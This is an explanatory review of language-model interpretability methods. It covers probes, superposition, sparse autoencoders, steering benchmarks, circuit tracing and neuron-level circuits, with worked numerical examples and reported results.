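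Unit 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for single units, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four sources of text, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues then ranked the sentences along random directions in activity space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of top examples. A consistent set of top examples is therefore no reason to think that a unit is meaningful within the model.

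They trace much of the illusion to the geometry of the model's activity. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of activity space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. Suppose that, among the Quora questions, those about songs happen to lie farthest in some direction. They will be the top examples for that direction, whatever it represents. Among Wikipedia sentences, a different cluster will lie farthest in that direction.

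The obvious remedy is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that help predict a particular next word, takes top examples from a large collection of different sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text. Even varied top examples don't show what a unit does at moderate activations, though its activation may be moderate most of the time.

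Some researchers generate the input that most activates a unit instead of searching for it. They adjust an image until the unit's activation stops rising, but the result can also mislead. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to visual noise. The image that maximises its activation may be a plain grey square, although the images it actually responds to look like television static. Leavitt and Morcos accept such generated images as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that the unit is responsible for some part of the network's behaviour.

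### Probes and the information a model uses

A probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains to read a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activity. Researchers have often taken high accuracy to mean that the network uses the property.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of network trained on sentences in mixed tenses.

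Much of the information had come from the word embeddings the networks started with, which are numerical descriptions of words produced by earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for this type of network fell to about 61%. A probe may therefore detect information left over from earlier training. These were small, older networks, but modern language models also go through general training before anyone tests them on a particular task.

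To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it and look for a change in behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the model that contains unit 221. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used:

h_new = h − (w · h) w

Here h is the activity, w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, and w · h is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. If h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and the new activity is (0.8, −0.6). A probe that uses w now gets 0 whatever the original activity was. Elazar and colleagues then trained another probe on what remained and removed its direction too, repeating this until a linear probe could do little better than always guessing the most common answer.

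Removing many directions could damage the model whatever they represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for three properties:

| | Accuracy of the probe | Word prediction, intact | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (broad classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
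| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but the model predicted words just as accurately after this information was removed. Removing information about parts of speech harmed word prediction far more than removing information about names, although the probe identified both about equally well. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing each property harmed word prediction, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

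The test removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove properties correlated with the intended one. It becomes uninformative when a property occupies too many directions. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions. This lowered accuracy to 7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12%.

The result for phrases also depends on the task. In the table, the model's input included the word it had to predict. On the harder task it was originally trained for, predicting hidden words, it was right 57.7% of the time. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so the model may use that information slightly after all. Elazar and colleagues made these changes just before the model's final prediction.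 They suggest that the model may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case a probe at that late point would detect information the model no longer used.

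## Features spread across neurons in language models

Unit 221 seemed to detect something different in each collection of text. Many neurons in language models are just as hard to describe within a single collection, because they respond to several things with nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some neurons in the networks they studied respond to a single recognisable property of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

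A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. If the network represents a feature by a direction in activity space, several neurons may encode it together. Neurons can then be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, for two reasons. The features' directions may not line up with the neurons, even though there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Or there may be more features than neurons, so their directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this overlapping arrangement superposition.

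### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features with only two neurons, whose activations can be negative. It can place the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: French text | 1 | 0 |
| 2: computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3: a recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1's activation is −0.5 for both code and recipes, so recording it alone can't distinguish them. The two differ in the sign of neuron 2's activation.

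A downstream unit can look for a feature by weighting each neuron by its value in that feature's row and adding up. For the feature it is looking for, the total is 1. For any other feature, the total is the overlap between the two directions, which is −0.5 for every pair. For code and recipes, for example,

(−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5

If the downstream units replace negative totals with zero, this overlap causes no errors when only one feature is present. French text, for example, gives the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0. But if a text contains both French and code, the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87, and the readouts for French and code each fall to 0.5. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and all three readouts are 0.

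This arrangement works best when the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of texts, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. The network could instead give French and code a neuron each and always output 0.05 for recipes, but the error would then be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, which is 12 times as large. If each feature is present half the time, dropping a feature is better, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.56 for overlapping directions.

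Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer neurons h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

How a network with two neurons represented five features of unequal importance depended on how rare the features were. When they were common, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. This network used a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Networks without one never represented more features than neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the experiment with equally important features and describes the intermediate case, in which the directions overlap but the network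 still drops some features.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network has room for far more of them than a plane does. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Their experiments show that superposition can occur and when it is useful, but a particular neuron in a language model might be polysemantic for some other reason.

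Superposition also limits what anyone can learn by removing one neuron. In the example, silencing either neuron affects more than one feature. Silencing neuron 1 erases French but also lowers the readouts for code and recipes from 1 to 0.75. Silencing neuron 2 leaves French intact but makes code and recipes indistinguishable, since either one gives 0.25 on both readouts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

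If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the language model's activity. The method descends from sparse coding, an idea from neuroscience in which a few active elements from a large set represent each image. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding could explain the receptive fields of many V1 cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models.

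The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity x of one layer at every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Convert each x into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂). The list may be 64 times as long as x.
3. Rebuild the activity from that list, x̂ = W_dec z + b₁. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activity space, and each entry of z sets how much of that direction to add.
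4. Adjust the weights and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce a loss. A common form is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

5. Collect the texts in which each entry of z is highest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. The description becomes the label.

The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z, and λ sets the balance between the terms. Researchers hold the columns of W_dec at a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Alternatively, the autoencoder can keep only the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero, which makes the second term unnecessary. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this method on a network trained on brain recordings.

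The example with three features shows why rebuilding the activity is not enough. French text puts the two neurons at (1, 0). An autoencoder that had found the right three directions could rebuild this with z = (1, 0, 0). But the three directions add up to zero, so z = (2, 1, 1) rebuilds it equally well, and anyone reading those values would wrongly conclude that the text also contained code and a recipe. The second term of the loss is λ for (1, 0, 0) and 4λ for (2, 1, 1), so training favours the correct one.

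Researchers usually call the entries of z features too, but it is a hypothesis that they correspond to features of the language model. The autoencoder's loss does not involve the language model's output. Like principal component analysis, the autoencoder favors patterns that account for a lot of activity, whether or not the model's later computation depends on them.

### Active, well labelled and without effect

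An autoencoder's feature adds zᵢdᵢ to the layer's activity, where dᵢ is its direction. Suppose the output of interest, m, is the amount by which the model favours the word "Austin" over "Dallas", and that m is a weighted sum of the layer's activity with weights u. The feature then contributes

zᵢ × (u · dᵢ)

If u · dᵢ is zero, the feature lies in an output-null direction and contributes nothing to the output, however active it is. Its label could still be accurate. For example, "cities in Texas" is the right label for a feature that is active whenever the text mentions a city in Texas, even if this output doesn't depend on it.

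Real models are not simple weighted sums, so researchers test a feature's effect on the output in three ways. Attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it, zᵢ × ∂m/∂zᵢ. Researchers can calculate this for every feature at once. In ablation, they set the feature to zero, or to its average, and run the model again. In steering, they set the feature to a chosen value, or add a multiple of its direction to the activity, and check whether the model's text changes.

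The tests can disagree. Suppose that the output stays at zero until the feature passes a threshold, m = ReLU(z − 2):

| | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution | 0 | 3 |
| Output lost on ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Output after steering z to 4 | 2 | 2 |

When z is 1, the feature has no effect on the output. Attribution and ablation both show this correctly, but steering produces a strong response. Steering therefore shows that a feature can change the output, but not that it was doing so. Stimulating neurons in a brain has the same weakness. When z is 3, attribution overstates how much the output would drop without the feature, because it assumes the output would keep falling at the same rate as z falls to zero. Ablation can understate a feature's contribution when a second feature can produce the same effect.

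### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge autoencoders by the quality of the labels given to their features. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's label and passages with certain words marked, then predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature. A high score means the label describes when the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on trained language models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both versions of Pythia, a family of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. A control in which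 the input was fresh noise at every word scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased.

A model with random weights can't write a sentence, so none of its features contributes to competent language use. Its features still get good labels because a random network responds to the same word in much the same way each time, and a description such as "active on the word *because*" is easy to check. Bolukbasi and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when annotators found patterns in the top examples for random directions.

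In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they responded to more abstract properties. In random models, they were still active on only one word or a few. So the result does not show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Heap and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen and others on networks that read chess games, where autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. However, an average label score does not establish that the model learned and uses the features.

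### Detecting a concept and changing the output

If autoencoders find the features that a model uses, changing those features should be a good way to control the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that did not. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

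The simplest comparison method was the difference in means, which is the average activity for passages with the concept minus the average for passages without it. Each detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
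| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting (asking a language model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Autoencoder features did badly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Counting words, which ignores the model's activity, detected concepts nearly as well as any other method. A method that detects concepts well may therefore reveal very little about what drives the model, even if it reveals a lot about the text.

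The direction trained for both tasks steered much better than the other directions because its training rewarded an effect on the output. This suggests that a single direction can steer a model effectively, but that such directions are hard to find from activity alone.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders performed poorly partly because of their labels, which came from an automatic system that tends to describe particular words and miss abstract concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label the features, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model by adjusting a small number of weights. This is a substantial improvement, although LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison, well behind prompting. The supervised method also needs the kind of labelled data that autoencoders were supposed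 to make unnecessary.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported another disappointing result for autoencoder features. They compared the features with an ordinary linear probe at detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised by tricks that were absent from the training examples. The probe, which used the model's activity, scored 0.999 on the prompts with unfamiliar tricks. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected a small number of features to handle the unfamiliar tricks better, because an ordinary probe can more easily fit accidents of the training data.

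The autoencoder's reconstruction lost some of the information in the original activity. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original, its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but keep using the method for exploration. A feature for question marks had already helped them discover that all the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

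Even this advantage may not be specific to autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws in data with simpler methods too. They also failed to build a combination of probes and autoencoders that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team report that promising results misled them several times, then disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

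All these detection tests start with a concept the researchers chose. A model may have no single feature for "harmful intent" and may instead represent violence, secrecy and many other things separately. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would have no feature for it. Smith and colleagues consider this possibility and can't rule it out. The autoencoders' worse performance than a probe is therefore strong evidence that they are a poor way to build detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether the model uses the features they find. Testing whether it does requires tracing how those features affect the model's output.

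### Tracing features to an output

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and blocks called MLPs. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLPs contain the neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of each MLP from features active in that layer or an earlier one. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model had 30 million features.

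They could then build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for the features. In a smaller, 18-layer network, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. That is too inaccurate to explain any one answer, so for each prompt they add back whatever the features missed. The output then matches the original's exactly, but they warn that the replacement may still produce it by a different mechanism. The models of cortex described earlier had the same weakness, since matching the recorded activity did not ensure that they responded correctly to silencing.

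An attribution graph links the features active on one prompt. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. Given a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer network correctly continued with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initial letters, and from there to a feature that promoted "DAG".

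About a hundred features are active at each token, and most seem to matter little. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes in a graph and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. The discarded features are like neurons that fire during a task but contribute little to it.

A low attribution can be misleading, however. The word "National" had minimal influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it affects the model's attention patterns. Their method holds those patterns fixed, so it can't detect this influence. They therefore check the graphs by pushing the original model's activity along a feature's direction and seeing whether other features and the output change as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

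### The case for going back to neurons

All this effort assumes that neurons themselves are unsuitable building blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute that. They worked with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and began with grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the strength of that preference. They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones as a circuit and held all the others at their average activation. They then calculated

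faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with everything − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the averaged model and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with the circuit's neurons held at their averages and the rest left unchanged, and should be close to 0. Using both measures guards against choosing a circuit that includes useful neurons but omits equally good substitutes.

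About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons brought both measures close to their ideal values. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers treated the entries of each MLP's output as neurons, when each entry is a weighted sum of the MLP's neurons. Circuits built from the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these outputs. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features by using a more accurate attribution method.

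Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's case studies. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Attribution picked out 257 neurons. From these, they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

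The "state" group was the exception. Its six neurons were active, had suitable descriptions (one was for statehood) and had passed the attribution threshold, but steering them with multipliers between −4 and 4 did not change the top answer. This may be due to how attribution was scored, which was by each neuron's effect on the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. A neuron that raised all five equally would rank highly without changing their order. Whether these neurons are relevant therefore depends on which output is considered.

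These results are compatible with superposition. In the example with two neurons, a task that involved only French text would need only neuron 1, even though neuron 1 also responds to code and recipes. A circuit for one task can therefore consist of a few neurons even if every one of them has unrelated roles in other tasks. This is also why a description that fits a neuron on questions about capitals may not fit it on other inputs, and why steering that neuron in ordinary use could have side effects.

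Arora and colleagues have good arguments for trying neurons first. Neurons are the model's own parts, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. Autoencoders also produce misleading features. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does. A feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short", because the feature for "short" already includes that fact. Someone who ablated the general feature on that word would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the first letter. Arora and colleagues also object that Ameisen's team did not report a direct comparison in which neurons replaced the features. The team reported only a version that set weakly active neurons to zero, so it is unclear how much the features added.

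Arora and colleagues admit, however, that 257 neurons for one simple question are hard to interpret, and they selected the 23 they discuss partly because the descriptions made sense. This selection is a milder form of the physiologist's habit of reporting well-tuned cells. If groups of neurons turn out to be the meaningful parts, researchers still have to find those groups, which is close to the problem autoencoders were meant to solve. The two sides are also closer than they seem, since Ameisen and colleagues say that their method would still be useful with neurons. The evidence now favours trying neurons before training an autoencoder to trace how a model produces a specific answer, but polysemantic neurons remain a serious obstacle to discovering what a model represents across all kinds of text.

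### Choosing patterns by their effects

Researchers can also look for directions by starting from the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how internal activity affects the model's later outputs and averages that effect over many contexts to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The resulting set of patterns is called the J-space.

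Anthropic, which published the work, reports that these patterns are smaller than the model's other representations but that its performance on certain tasks depends on them. For instance, when the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, with correct grammar and simple facts, but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Errors in small patterns add little to the total error of an autoencoder trained to rebuild activity, so it could easily miss some of the patterns that matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

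The lens selects patterns for their influence on words, so finding that they influence words is not much of a test. The finding that blocking them damaged some abilities and spared others is more informative. Averaging across contexts can also hide patterns the model uses. If a pattern makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens will miss it, even though the model may depend on it every time.
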